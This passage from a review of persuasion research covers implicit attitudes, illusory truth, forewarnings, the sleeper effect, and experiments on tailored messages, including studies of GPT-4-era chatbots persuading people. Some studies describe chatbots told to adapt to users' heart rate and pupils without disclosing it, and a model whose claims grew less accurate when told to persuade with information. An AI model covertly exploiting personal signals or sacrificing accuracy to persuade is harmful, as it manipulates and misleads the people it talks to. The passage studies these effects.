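Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated Olson and Fazio's study across many laboratories with 1,478 adults, using a plan registered in advance. The result depended on how they decided which participants had been aware. When they excluded "aware" participants by Olson and Fazio's own criterion, a small effect remained, so in that sense the original finding replicated. They found no effect when they used three other criteria.

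If the result depends on which participants the researchers exclude, the remaining effect may come from people who noticed something but were missed by the original questions. The effect may also be real but too small to detect reliably. In *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data and considered the replication's evidence for unaware conditioning weak.

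Even people who noticed the pairings may not have realized that the pairings influenced them. A participant can remember that the yellow character appeared with puppies and still believe that she likes it for its face. Experimenters who ask whether she noticed the pairing are testing her awareness of a pattern in the stimuli, but not whether she has traced her liking back to it. An advertiser can benefit even if she noticed the pairing, as long as she doesn't make that connection.

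### Attitudes people may not know they have

Psychologists who study the third claim use implicit measures, which infer attitudes from speed or errors instead of from what people say. The best known is the Implicit Association Test, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz introduced in 1998. Participants sort words or pictures as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, the left key is for flowers and pleasant words, and the right key is for insects and unpleasant words. In another round, insects share a key with pleasant words, and flowers with unpleasant ones. Most people are slower in the second round, and researchers use the difference to measure how closely people associate flowers with pleasantness.

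The score, called *D*, divides the difference in average response time by the standard deviation of all the person's response times. Suppose she averages 700 milliseconds in the first round and 850 in the second, with a standard deviation of 300. Then *D* = (850 − 700) / 300 = 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a moderate preference for flowers. The full procedure calculates this separately for practice and main trials and averages the two. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps people from getting large scores merely because they respond slowly.

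The same method, used with faces of different races or the names of brands, has led to thousands of studies and a large training industry. But a single test is too noisy to support firm conclusions about an individual. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Lai put the average correlation between a person's scores on two occasions at about 0.50. At that level, someone who scores in the upper half of a group the first time has a two-in-three chance of doing so again, compared with one in two by chance.

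The test also predicts behaviour weakly. Greenwald and colleagues (2009) put the average correlation between race versions of the test and behaviour at 0.24, and Oswald and colleagues (2013), using a somewhat different set of studies, put it at 0.15. Squaring these correlations shows that the test accounts for about 6% and 2% of the variation in behaviour. Greenwald and colleagues reply that a small bias matters when it affects many people, or many decisions about the same person. The argument is reasonable, and it also applies to small effects of advertising. It supports using the test to compare large groups, but gives no reason to think that a hidden attitude controls what any one person does.

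It is also doubtful that people are unaware of these attitudes. In *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes*, Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked people to predict their own results on tests about several social groups, and the predictions were surprisingly accurate. The tests don't ask people for their opinions, but that doesn't make the attitudes unconscious. People may know they have a reaction and decline to endorse it.

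When a quick reaction and a considered opinion differ, the quick reaction may matter more under pressure. Some experimental evidence suggests that people whose implicit and stated preferences between generic and branded food conflict tend to follow the implicit preference when hurried and the stated preference when they have time. This matters for warnings, which may change one without changing the other. Trendel, Mazodier and Vohs (2018) compared ways of telling people that an advertisement had misled them or that a company had recalled a product. Plain text and pictures changed what people said about the brand to a similar extent, but pictures, or text that made people imagine the scene, changed their implicit attitudes more than plain text did.

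*A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher et al., 2019) tested whether changing an implicit measure also changes behaviour, which matters to anyone who designs warnings. It covered 492 studies with 87,418 participants and used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures never tested in the same experiment through other procedures that both were tested against. The procedures changed implicit measures, usually by less than *d* = 0.30. The most effective ones repeatedly linked two concepts, gave people a goal, or used up their attention. Changes in behaviour were trivial, and the changes in implicit measures did not explain them.

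Most of these studies tested for an immediate effect in one short session, so they can't rule out that a lasting change in someone's associations, built up over months of advertising, would affect what she buys. But they do make it hard to infer a change in behavior from a change in reaction times, an inference that many claims about subconscious persuasion rely on.

### Seeing the message and missing the effect

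The failures above mainly concern the strongest claims, that unseen words can direct people or that a passing word can set off a whole pattern of behaviour. Anchoring and illusory truth have held up much better, in many replications by different researchers. Participants in those experiments see the number or hear the repeated claim, but they miss its connection to their judgement.

In a study described in their 1977 review, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right 40% of the time and the pair on the far left 12% of the time. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the researchers suggested it, almost all denied that it could have mattered.

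Newell and Shanks (2014), who think psychologists have greatly exaggerated unconscious influences on decisions, dispute this reading. They suggest that people examined the stockings from left to right and preferred each new pair if it seemed no worse than the last. If so, position was nobody's reason for choosing, and the shoppers were right to deny that it was. They may have been fully aware of the comparison they were making. But even on this account, a shopkeeper who knew the rule could determine which pair they chose by hanging it on the right, and the shoppers would still believe they had picked the best one.

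## Laboratory studies of people who were warned

Nisbett and Wilson asked their shoppers about position only after they had chosen, when knowing about it could no longer change the choice. Other researchers have warned people while they could still act. Some described a bias, such as the pull of an irrelevant number, while others said that part of the coming information would be false or that a speaker would try to change the listener's mind. Most of these warnings helped somewhat, but how much depended heavily on when they came and what people were able to do with them.

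### Numbers and repeated claims

In their 1996 experiments, Wilson, Houston and colleagues warned some participants about anchoring. They said that a number already in people's heads can influence their answers, and asked the participants to be careful not to let that happen. As the researchers had predicted, these participants' estimates still moved towards the number.

Participants who knew the subject did better in those experiments, but knowledge does not necessarily protect people from repeated falsehoods. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues tested the usual assumption that repeating "The Atlantic Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth" would not make anyone believe it. Their participants read a set of statements, rated old and new statements for truth, and answered questions that showed which facts they knew. Repetition raised the average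 truth ratings of false statements even among people who knew the right answer, though such a shift can happen while most people still reject the claim.

The researchers compared two models of how this could happen. In one, people search their memory first and rely on how easy the statement feels only if they find nothing. In the other, people may rely on that feeling even when they know the answer, and they use their knowledge only when they don't rely on the feeling. The second model fitted the data better.

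Knowledge can still help if people use it the first time they read a claim. Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020), in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True*, describe work by Brashier and colleagues in which judging each claim at first reading reduced the later effect of repetition, but only for falsehoods that participants knew enough to reject. They also cite a 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, in which the average effect of repetition was *d* = 0.45 in studies that asked for a truth judgement at first reading and 0.62 in studies that did not.

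Telling people about the effect has worked less well. In *Unveiling the truth*, Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2016) told participants that repetition makes statements seem true and asked them to prevent this. In the first experiment, they advised participants to consider whether they had already seen each statement during the session, and the warning made no significant difference. In the second, they added control questions and reminders to make sure people understood the warning, and the effect shrank but did not disappear. They found no sign that participants overcorrected, as Petty and colleagues' students had done when judging a speaker. Nadarevic and Ziegler report in *Do warnings eliminate the truth effect for mock tweets* that Calio and colleagues had the same limited success in a 2020 study. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) report that people open to the effect tend to underestimate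 how much repetition sways them, which may give them little reason to make a large correction.

A much simpler warning did better when it came early. Jalbert and colleagues had 220 students read 36 trivia claims, such as "Walruses use their tusks primarily for mating", which is true. They told about half the students beforehand that half the claims were false. Three to six days later, all the students rated the truth of those claims and 36 new ones on a six-point scale, with no further warning. Across three experiments, repetition raised truth ratings more than twice as much in people who had no warning before they first read the claims. A warning given only at the rating stage had no detectable effect.

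The early warning didn't mention psychology. It probably worked by making students read more critically, so that they stored less of each claim in memory as fact. A warning at the rating stage came too late for that, and it added little because the question "Is this statement true or false?" already implied that some claims were false. *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect* supports this account. In its experiments, warnings reduced the credibility that claims gained from repetition. Both repeated and new claims seemed more credible when surrounded by blatantly true statements than by blatantly false ones, whether or not participants had been warned.

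These results also suggest that most published studies underestimate the illusory truth effect in everyday life. Researchers usually tell participants that some statements will be false, or ask them to judge truth from the start. Advertisers who repeat a claim do neither. Marta kept seeing the lender's £59 in her inbox and video feed, and nobody had warned her before she first saw it that some of what she read would be false.

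### Warnings given after misleading information

Outside the laboratory, a warning often comes too late to change how someone first took in a message. Eyewitness research is the best test of what a late warning can still do. In the classic experiment, Loftus and colleagues (1978) showed participants slides of a traffic accident, one of which included a yield sign. Participants later answered questions, one of which mentioned a stop sign in passing. Many such studies have found that people then remember the original detail less well, or report the false one as something they saw.

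Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 studies in which participants were warned after receiving misinformation, just before the memory test. On average, the warnings cut the misinformation effect to less than half its size. Participants got better at the questions on which they had been misled and hardly any worse at the others, so the warnings did not simply make them doubt everything.

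The warnings varied in how specific they were. The vaguest said only that the account participants had read might contain errors, for example because an inexperienced police cadet had written it. Others said that it did contain errors, or that none of the correct answers had appeared in it. The most specific named the false detail. When Wright (1993) told participants that the woman in the slides had not eaten cereal, the effect almost disappeared, but only someone who already knows the truth can give such a warning.

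Blank and Launay also looked at warnings that explained why the misinformation was there, much as researchers do when they debrief participants after an experiment. Only three studies used this method, but it seemed to be among the most effective. Blank and Launay suggest that an explanation helps people see the task as a search for two conflicting memories and makes them more willing to do it. Just announcing that the account contained errors might only make them suspicious.

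Eyewitnesses saw the accident, so a late warning can send them back to a memory that is at least partly independent of the misinformation. People who rate trivia or estimate numbers may have no such memory, for example if they never knew what walruses use their tusks for. This is probably why warnings just before the test work for eyewitnesses but did nothing for the students Jalbert and colleagues tested. If so, a late warning about a sales message should help a customer who already knew the usual price much more than one who learned it from the seller.

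### Warnings about a coming appeal

Most experiments on forewarning use speeches or articles that argue for a position. Wood and Quinn ran two meta-analyses of these experiments, one of 25 studies that measured attitudes between the warning and the appeal, and one of 23 studies that measured them after the appeal. Some averages leave out studies that could not be included. In the table, a positive *d* means that warned people moved towards the speaker's position, and a negative *d* means that they moved away from it.

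| When attitudes were measured, and for whom | Studies | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the appeal, all | 20 | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| Before the appeal, less involving topics | 18 | 0.41 | 0.32 to 0.50 |
| Before the appeal, involving topics | 3 | −0.31 | −0.61 to −0.02 |
| After the appeal, all | 17 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.28 |
| After the appeal, less involving topics | 6 | −0.01 | −0.25 to 0.23 |
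| After the appeal, involving topics | 6 | −0.92 | −1.22 to −0.63 |
| After the appeal, people distracted after the warning | 3 | 0.20 | −0.11 to 0.50 |

In these studies, a topic is involving if it will soon affect the person. Several experimenters told students that their university would introduce compulsory final-year exams, either immediately or some years later. Students who expected to sit the exams had reason to think about them, and a warning led these students to think of objections to the coming argument.

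The average effect for involving topics is probably too large. Two experiments by Chen and colleagues, with 10 and 20 people in each group, produced effects of −2.31 and −2.70, which are implausibly large for a warning. The other four experiments still average about −0.6.

When the topic mattered little, people had no strong opinion to defend, and a warning threatened their self-image instead. Wood and Quinn found results that fit McGuire and Millman's idea that such people agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. Warned people shifted more when the speaker was an expert (0.71) than when he was a peer (−0.04), and more when they heard that the message had persuaded earlier audiences. They did not shift significantly when the warning gave the topic without the speaker's position, which counts against Cialdini's rival view that they were only moving to the middle. When experimenters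 cancelled the appeal, the average shift fell to 0.08.

The self-image account explains early agreement better than the simpler idea that people were sensibly treating an expert's opinion as evidence. In two studies, people who learned about the appeal but did not expect to hear it did not change their minds much. However, the studies with expert speakers also tended to use factual topics and live warnings, so the effects of speaker, topic and warning are hard to separate. In the three studies that varied involvement directly, less involved people shifted by only 0.07, so early agreement is not automatic.

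The agreement did not last once people received the appeal. Warned people who cared about the topic were then less persuaded than unwarned people, while those who did not care were about equally persuaded. Resistance was about the same whether the warning told people only that someone meant to persuade them (−0.45), only the topic and position (−0.42), or all of this (−0.39). If resistance came mainly from reactance, a warning that stressed the intent to persuade should have produced more of it.

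In three studies, a warning no longer reduced persuasion when participants worked on an unrelated task before the appeal. The same was true in three others, where a short questionnaire and a delay followed the warning. Asking people to write down their thoughts after the warning increased resistance, to an effect size of −0.64. These findings suggest that people resist by preparing arguments, which takes effort. Verwijmeren and colleagues' warning about hidden brand names still worked when people had a demanding memory task, so being cautious about a passing impulse may take less effort than preparing an argument.

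Even successful warnings left much of the persuasion in place. Five studies also included people who received neither a warning nor a message, which allows a rough estimate of how much persuasion the warning removed. In Fukada's study (1986), warned people were 0.85 standard deviations closer to the message's position than people who had never heard it, and 0.54 further from it than unwarned listeners. So the message moved unwarned listeners by about 1.39 standard deviations, and the warning removed roughly 40% of that. The same calculation gives about a third for Hass and Grady (1975) and 70% for Romero and colleagues (1996). In one of the remaining two studies, warned people were more persuaded than unwarned ones, and in the other they ended up further from the message's position than people who had not heard it.

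An earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies by Benoit (1998) found that warnings reduced persuasion by an average of *r* = 0.18, which converts to *d* = 0.37, almost the same as Wood and Quinn's 0.38. Benoit concluded that the effect was uniform across the conditions he examined. With more studies, and with experiments that varied involvement and distraction directly, Wood and Quinn found cases in which a warning had no effect.

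Quinn and Wood (2004) conclude in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals* that a warning should point out what the appeal threatens, encourage people to think about the specific issue and its consequences, and reach them when they are not distracted. They also advise against dwelling on how gullible people are, since some may agree early to avoid looking foolish. Fraud warnings that open with the number of victims who thought they were too clever to be fooled may run this risk.

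### Warnings compared with rebuttals

A warning leaves people to find their own objections, while a rebuttal supplies them. Walter and Murphy compared the two in *How to Unring the Bell* (2018), a meta-analysis of 65 attempts to correct misinformation. Rebuttals given after the misinformation reduced belief in it more (*r* = 0.38, or about 0.82 standard deviations) than forewarnings did (*r* = 0.16, or about 0.32). The forewarning effect is close to the one Benoit found, although the two meta-analyses covered different kinds of message.

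This fits the information view of persuasion, but it doesn't show that late corrections are better than early ones, because the rebuttals also contained more information. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects (*d* = 1.14 to 1.33) but that much of the misinformation persisted afterwards (*d* = 0.75 to 1.06). More of it persisted when people had come up with their own reasons for believing it.

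This last finding matters for tailored messages because a chatbot can ask someone to explain why an idea appeals to her, and the reasons she gives then make the idea hard to correct later.

### When people forget why they distrusted a message

A person who discounts a message today may stop discounting it later. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) defines this sleeper effect as a delayed increase in the impact of a message that came with a reason to discount it. The idea goes back to wartime research on American army films, which Hovland and colleagues published in 1949. On some questions, soldiers agreed with a film more nine weeks after seeing it than they had after five days.

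Psychologists first thought that people remembered the message but stopped connecting it with its source. Pratkanis and colleagues proposed instead that the influence of both fades, but at different speeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an article moves a reader 10 points towards its conclusion, and that learning a company paid for it then moves her back 9, leaving her one point up. A month later the article's influence has faded to 6 points and the disclosure's to 2, so she is 4 points up and more persuaded than she was on the first day.

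For decades, researchers struggled to reproduce the sleeper effect, in which a distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time. Many found only that the gap in persuasiveness between messages from trusted and distrusted sources narrowed, which can happen simply because the trusted message loses influence. Pratkanis and colleagues ran a long series of experiments to find out when the true effect occurs. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a textbook chapter, lists the conditions they found. People had to notice the important arguments, learn the reason for distrust after the message rather than before it, and immediately rate how trustworthy the source was.

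Kumkale and Albarracín (2004) then pooled the available studies and reached much the same conclusion. The effect appeared mainly when both the message and the reason for discounting it had a strong initial impact and people received the reason after the message. It was also stronger in people who were able and motivated to think about the message. Careful thought helps people resist weak arguments, but it also helps them remember a strong argument after they have forgotten who made it.

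Albarracín and colleagues (2017) describe the process as one in which the reason for discounting a message becomes harder to recall. They argue that the reverse can also happen, with a weak message from a credible speaker becoming more persuasive because people remember the speaker better than the poor arguments.

The sleeper effect depends on special conditions, so not every discredited message regains its influence. But those conditions are common where companies put their disclosures at the end. If Marta read a glowing article about the lender and found "paid partnership" underneath, she would have read the arguments before learning why she should distrust them. A notice at the top would give her the chance to read more critically, as the early warning did for Jalbert and colleagues' students, so the article would have less influence to regain later.

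### Students, short delays and guessing the aim

In most of these experiments, a warning reduced an influence but did not eliminate it. Warnings worked better when people could use them while reading, and worse when people were distracted, uninvolved or had nothing to check their judgement against. It is much less certain that the same would hold for the people advertisers and campaigns reach.

Many participants were students, and experimenters often chose topics to suit them, such as exams, tuition fees and teaching assistants. Students are used to reading carefully for a researcher, so they probably give a warning more attention than someone scrolling on a phone would. Later experiments that test warnings about chatbots on broader samples are useful partly for this reason.

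The delays were also short. Wood and Quinn included only studies in which the appeal followed the warning within 15 minutes, and only one report gave enough detail to calculate effects two weeks later. Jalbert and colleagues' delay of three to six days is long for this research. The sleeper effect makes the shortage of later measurements more serious, because someone who looks resistant at the end of a session may no longer be resistant a month later.

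Participants may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted. Anyone who hears that a message is designed to change her attitudes, and then has to report them, can see that resisting is one way to do well. This is less of a worry in eyewitness studies because, as Blank and Launay point out, wanting to please the experimenter doesn't help people give the right answer unless they can remember it. Opinions have no right answer, so that reasoning doesn't apply to them. Wood and Quinn also note that few researchers checked what the warnings made people feel, so the motives they describe are inferred from the pattern of results. Most of the forewarning studies were small and were done before researchers commonly registered their plans in advance, and the history of priming research is a reason to treat their exact averages with caution.

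For tailored messages, the largest gap in this evidence may be that the main averages all concern arguments against what participants already believed. Wood and Quinn found only four studies in which people expected a more extreme version of their own view, and the warning did not measurably change their attitudes before the appeal (*d* = −0.10, with an interval from −0.45 to 0.26). A sender who knows something about the recipient can usually start with something she already believes. The loan advertisement opened with Marta's own complaint about the banks, and a warning that prompts people to defend their opinions would have given her no reason to object to it.

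## Experiments on whether tailoring makes a message stronger

The forewarning experiments don't show how much a sender gains by knowing what the recipient already believes. Other researchers have compared tailored messages with untailored ones, and their results range from a large advantage to almost none. The results vary partly because the studies compared the tailored message with different alternatives, and partly because they measured different outcomes, such as how persuasive people found a message, what they believed after it, or what they did.

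### The choice of comparison

Suppose a lender has two advertisements, one built around a countdown and one around testimonials. Half its customers respond more to the first and half to the second. The invented figures in the table show how many points each approach adds to their interest in applying.

| Approach | Countdown-prone half | Testimonial-prone half | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
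| Countdown to everyone | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Testimonials to everyone | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Each customer gets the better-suited advertisement | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Each customer gets the worse-suited advertisement | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

Well-suited advertisements have twice the effect of badly suited ones, but one sixth more effect than the countdown sent to everyone. The lender would never send people the wrong advertisement on purpose, so the smaller figure shows how much it gains from tailoring.

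The lender also has to guess which half a customer belongs to. If it guesses right 75% of the time, the tailored average drops to about 6.1 points (0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3.5). Below about 71% accuracy, it would do better to send everyone the countdown.

### Personality, clicks and the advertising platform

The broadest evidence for tailoring is a 2022 meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues, who pooled 702 experimental tests of how matching a message to its audience's motives affects attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Noetzel, Binder and Matthes (2024), in *More Than Meets the Eye*, give its average effect as *r* = 0.20 (equivalent to *d* = 0.41), while Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, give it as *r* = 0.17 (*d* = 0.35). Both are about medium by the standards of psychology. Because the tests matched messages to motives,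 the average is weak evidence about tailoring to age or postcode. Pooled averages of published studies also tend to overstate the effect, as the one for nudges did.

The best-known evidence on behaviour comes from three Facebook advertising campaigns, reported by Matz and colleagues in 2017, that reached about 3.5 million people. The researchers inferred users' extraversion or openness from the pages those users had liked, matched the words and pictures of advertisements to these traits, and counted clicks and purchases. Matched advertisements brought up to 40% more clicks, the figure mentioned in the first section, and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones.

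Eckles, Gordon and Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook does not decide at random who sees an advertisement. An advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform then shows the advertisement to the people in it who seem most likely to respond to that particular advertisement. If an advertiser sends two versions to the same 100,000 introverts, the platform may show each version to a different group of 10,000. One version may then get more clicks because it is better worded, or because the platform found more receptive people for it. Matz and colleagues replied that the platform's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but a comparison without random assignment can't settle the question, and nobody outside the company can see how the platform chose.

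Simchon and colleagues avoided the problem by showing people advertisements in a survey, though this measured something further from behaviour. They took ten real political advertisements that had run on Facebook in Britain and used a language model to estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness to experience, a personality trait that includes seeking novelty. British participants (440 in one study, 804 in the next) rated how persuasive they found each advertisement on a five-point scale, then took a personality test. For each standard deviation of distance between a person's openness and the advertisement's estimated appeal to open people, ratings fell by 0.07 of a point in the first study and 0.08 in the second.

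The researchers then asked two AI models to rewrite the advertisements for people high or low in openness. With GPT-3, the matching effect was 0.01 and narrowly missed statistical significance. With an early-2023 version of ChatGPT, it was 0.03, which was significant but less than half the effect of the original advertisements. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) that matched advertisements were still more persuasive when people saw a pop-up warning.

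Simchon and colleagues argue that effects this small add up. In their simulation, removing a typical mismatch would persuade about 2,490 more people in every 100,000. But the simulation counts people as persuaded if they rate the advertisement above the middle of the scale. The paper cites a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, so ratings account for only about 17% of the variation in those outcomes. Attitudes and intentions are in turn only a rough guide to how people vote.

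Tailoring can also weaken a message. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, had GPT-4 write Chinese advertisements for smartwatches and flu vaccination, with versions for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. In their first study, 189 people compared the two versions of each message and reported which was more persuasive, which improved their attitude more and which made them more likely to act. The expected match appeared in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, where conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for them.

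The content of the smartwatch messages explains part of the failure. GPT-4 wrote of "a timepiece of art" for open-minded readers and described health data, calls and payments for traditional readers. Most people buy a smartwatch for those functions, and participants in general preferred the version that described them. The whole sample also favoured the low-openness wording of the vaccine messages, by 0.82 to 1.01 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the one successful match (0.64 to 0.72). When Xu and colleagues fixed the product's main features in the prompt and let only the style vary, matching effects appeared for several traits and topics. They compared matched messages only with mismatched ones, so their design can't show whether matched messages would work better than a good general advertisement.

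### Debates and campaigns

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested tailoring in live debates, which give a sender more than the single chance a static advertisement does to use what it knows about a person. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms, either with each other or with GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers measured how much participants agreed with their opponent's side on a five-point scale.

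GPT-4 with the six facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with an ordinary human opponent (confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). This means that when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 did better about 64% of the time (1.812/2.812 = 64.4%).

That comparison both replaces a human with GPT-4 and adds the facts. GPT-4 without the facts raised the odds by 21.9%, which could easily be chance (the interval runs from −16.2% to 77.3%). Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so by the same conversion GPT-4 with the facts would beat GPT-4 without them about 60% of the time. The difference was only just significant (*p* = 0.04), with 150 debates in each group. Human opponents who received the facts did no better than those who didn't, though they had only a few minutes to read and use them.

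Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between the two versions of GPT-4. They suspect that the facts changed which points the model raised.

Most larger experiments have found smaller effects from tailoring. Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues tailored messages by choosing among existing video advertisements for each person. According to MIT News' *Study*, they first measured how well each advertisement raised support for a policy, either a 2021 immigration bill or universal basic income, among more than 23,000 people. They used the results to train a machine-learning model to predict which advertisement would work on whom. They then showed more than 5,000 new people the best advertisement overall, one picked at random, or one the model chose using one to four of the person's characteristics.

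Choosing the advertisement by a single characteristic, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best advertisement. Because tailoring beat the best single advertisement, this is some of the strongest evidence that it can work. But the benefit varied considerably between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment on a less common kind of campaign. Adding more characteristics brought no gain, plausibly because there was too little data on each kind of person. Four characteristics with three levels each make 81 kinds of person, which leaves about 284 of the 23,000 people for each, and those 284 were divided among two policies and many advertisements.

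Tailoring might work better for a company with more data. David Rand, one of the researchers, notes that Facebook learns whether people bought the product and can keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely finds out how anyone voted. The feedback that makes commercial tailoring promising also makes it harder for outsiders to test, as Eckles and colleagues' objection shows.

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write messages tailored to a person's real political and demographic details, messages tailored to the wrong details, and the best message it could without personal details. All three kinds moved opinions, but on average the accurately tailored messages were no more persuasive than the untailored one.

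Argyle and colleagues reached the same result in 2024, in the two studies of immigration and school policy described earlier. GPT-4 wrote tailored messages using each participant's age, sex, race, religion, income, occupation, home town, party, ideology and other details. Both the tailored and the generic messages moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and the tailored ones were no better at making participants willing to vote for a candidate who took the same position. The studies could reliably detect differences of about 1.5 points or more, so they may have missed a smaller advantage.

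They also asked a second model to summarise each message's main argument in a sentence, and the summaries of tailored and generic messages largely overlapped. GPT-4 had changed how the argument was presented but not the argument itself. If Salvi and colleagues are right that the personal facts in their study worked by changing which points GPT-4 raised, this may be why the same kind of data had so little effect here. This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and nobody has tested it by holding the data constant and varying only the choice of arguments.

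*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* is the largest test, covering 76,977 people in Britain and 707 political issues. The three ways of tailoring a chatbot described in the first section increased attitude change by an average of 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any study. An average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points.

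Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points over simply telling it to be persuasive. Telling it to appeal to the listener's core moral values, also a kind of tailoring, made it less persuasive than the simple instruction. Across the eight randomly assigned strategies, those that produced more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. But one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% otherwise.

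### Volume in place of tailoring

Most of these experiments used AI models that are now several generations old, as did comparisons of AI with human persuaders from the same period. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched the literature up to May 2025 and found AI and humans about equally persuasive (*g* = 0.02). Only one of their 12 estimates, from Salvi and colleagues' debates, involved personalisation.

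That tie has since ended. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with increasingly skilled human persuaders, over 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 participants. They instructed the models to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in the earlier study. Three of the four experiments measured each participant's attitude to one of ten British policies on a 0–100 scale.

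| Human persuaders | Change in attitude they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations.

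The AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to the debaters' speed and length, the lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion. But the limit also made the AI slower and briefer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the claims as the cause.

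In 71% of the human conversations, persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or attentive questions than on facts. Conversations in which they adapted to the person in these ways were no more persuasive than the rest.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't yet explain why messages with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. A longer list may also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, in which case it could achieve much of what tailoring is supposed to achieve without needing a profile. An advertiser with room for one line has to guess what will appeal to Marta, but a chatbot that writes 300 words at a time can try many arguments and follow up on her answers.

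A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, an AI told to explain concretely what a donation achieves raised donations by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised them by 6.6 pence.

Most of these effects faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. People who had talked about the charity were offered a new £1 about four and a half months later, and they gave no detectably larger share of it, whether an AI or a human had persuaded them.

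### Heart rate and pupils

Age and party give only a rough idea of what someone feels at a given moment. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that received bodily signals from the person it was talking to. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset with a built-in heart-rate sensor and eye cameras. Each held four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they had chosen. In two of the conversations, the model received the person's heart rate and pupil size with each reply, along with an instruction to infer their state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

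Participants did not know about this in the first two conversations. They rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't, a difference of 1.42 points (interval 0.66 to 2.17). Opinions moved less. Over the whole experiment, they shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (interval 0.06 to 1.07). People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals and 12 of 46 without. One participant said the chatbot's points were quite valid but that a very strong opinion had kept them from changing their mind.

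Halfway through, the experimenter told everyone about the sensing. Persuasiveness ratings then fell, and the chatbot's advantage from the signals shrank to 0.33 points, a difference that may be due to chance. The disclosure may not have caused these changes. It always came at the midpoint, because participants could not become unaware again, so tiredness, boredom or familiarity with the chatbot by the third conversation could have had the same effect. Attitudes moved at least as much after the disclosure as before it.

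Even the result from the first half doesn't show that the chatbot read anyone's emotions. The researchers switched on the signals and the instruction to adapt together, and in a preliminary test neither one alone produced much visible adaptation. A chatbot with the same instruction and made-up heart rates might have done as well. Also, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark with the signals, against 92% without them, so it may have persuaded people simply by asserting more. A larger experiment that gave the chatbot another person's signals in some conversations would settle whether the real signals mattered.

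### When tailoring would exploit a bias

None of these results shows that tailoring works by exploiting a bias. Noetzel and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that people find a message more personally relevant when it fits their data profile. Relevance can serve the reader well, as when a practical person learns that a watch can make payments, something she wanted to know.

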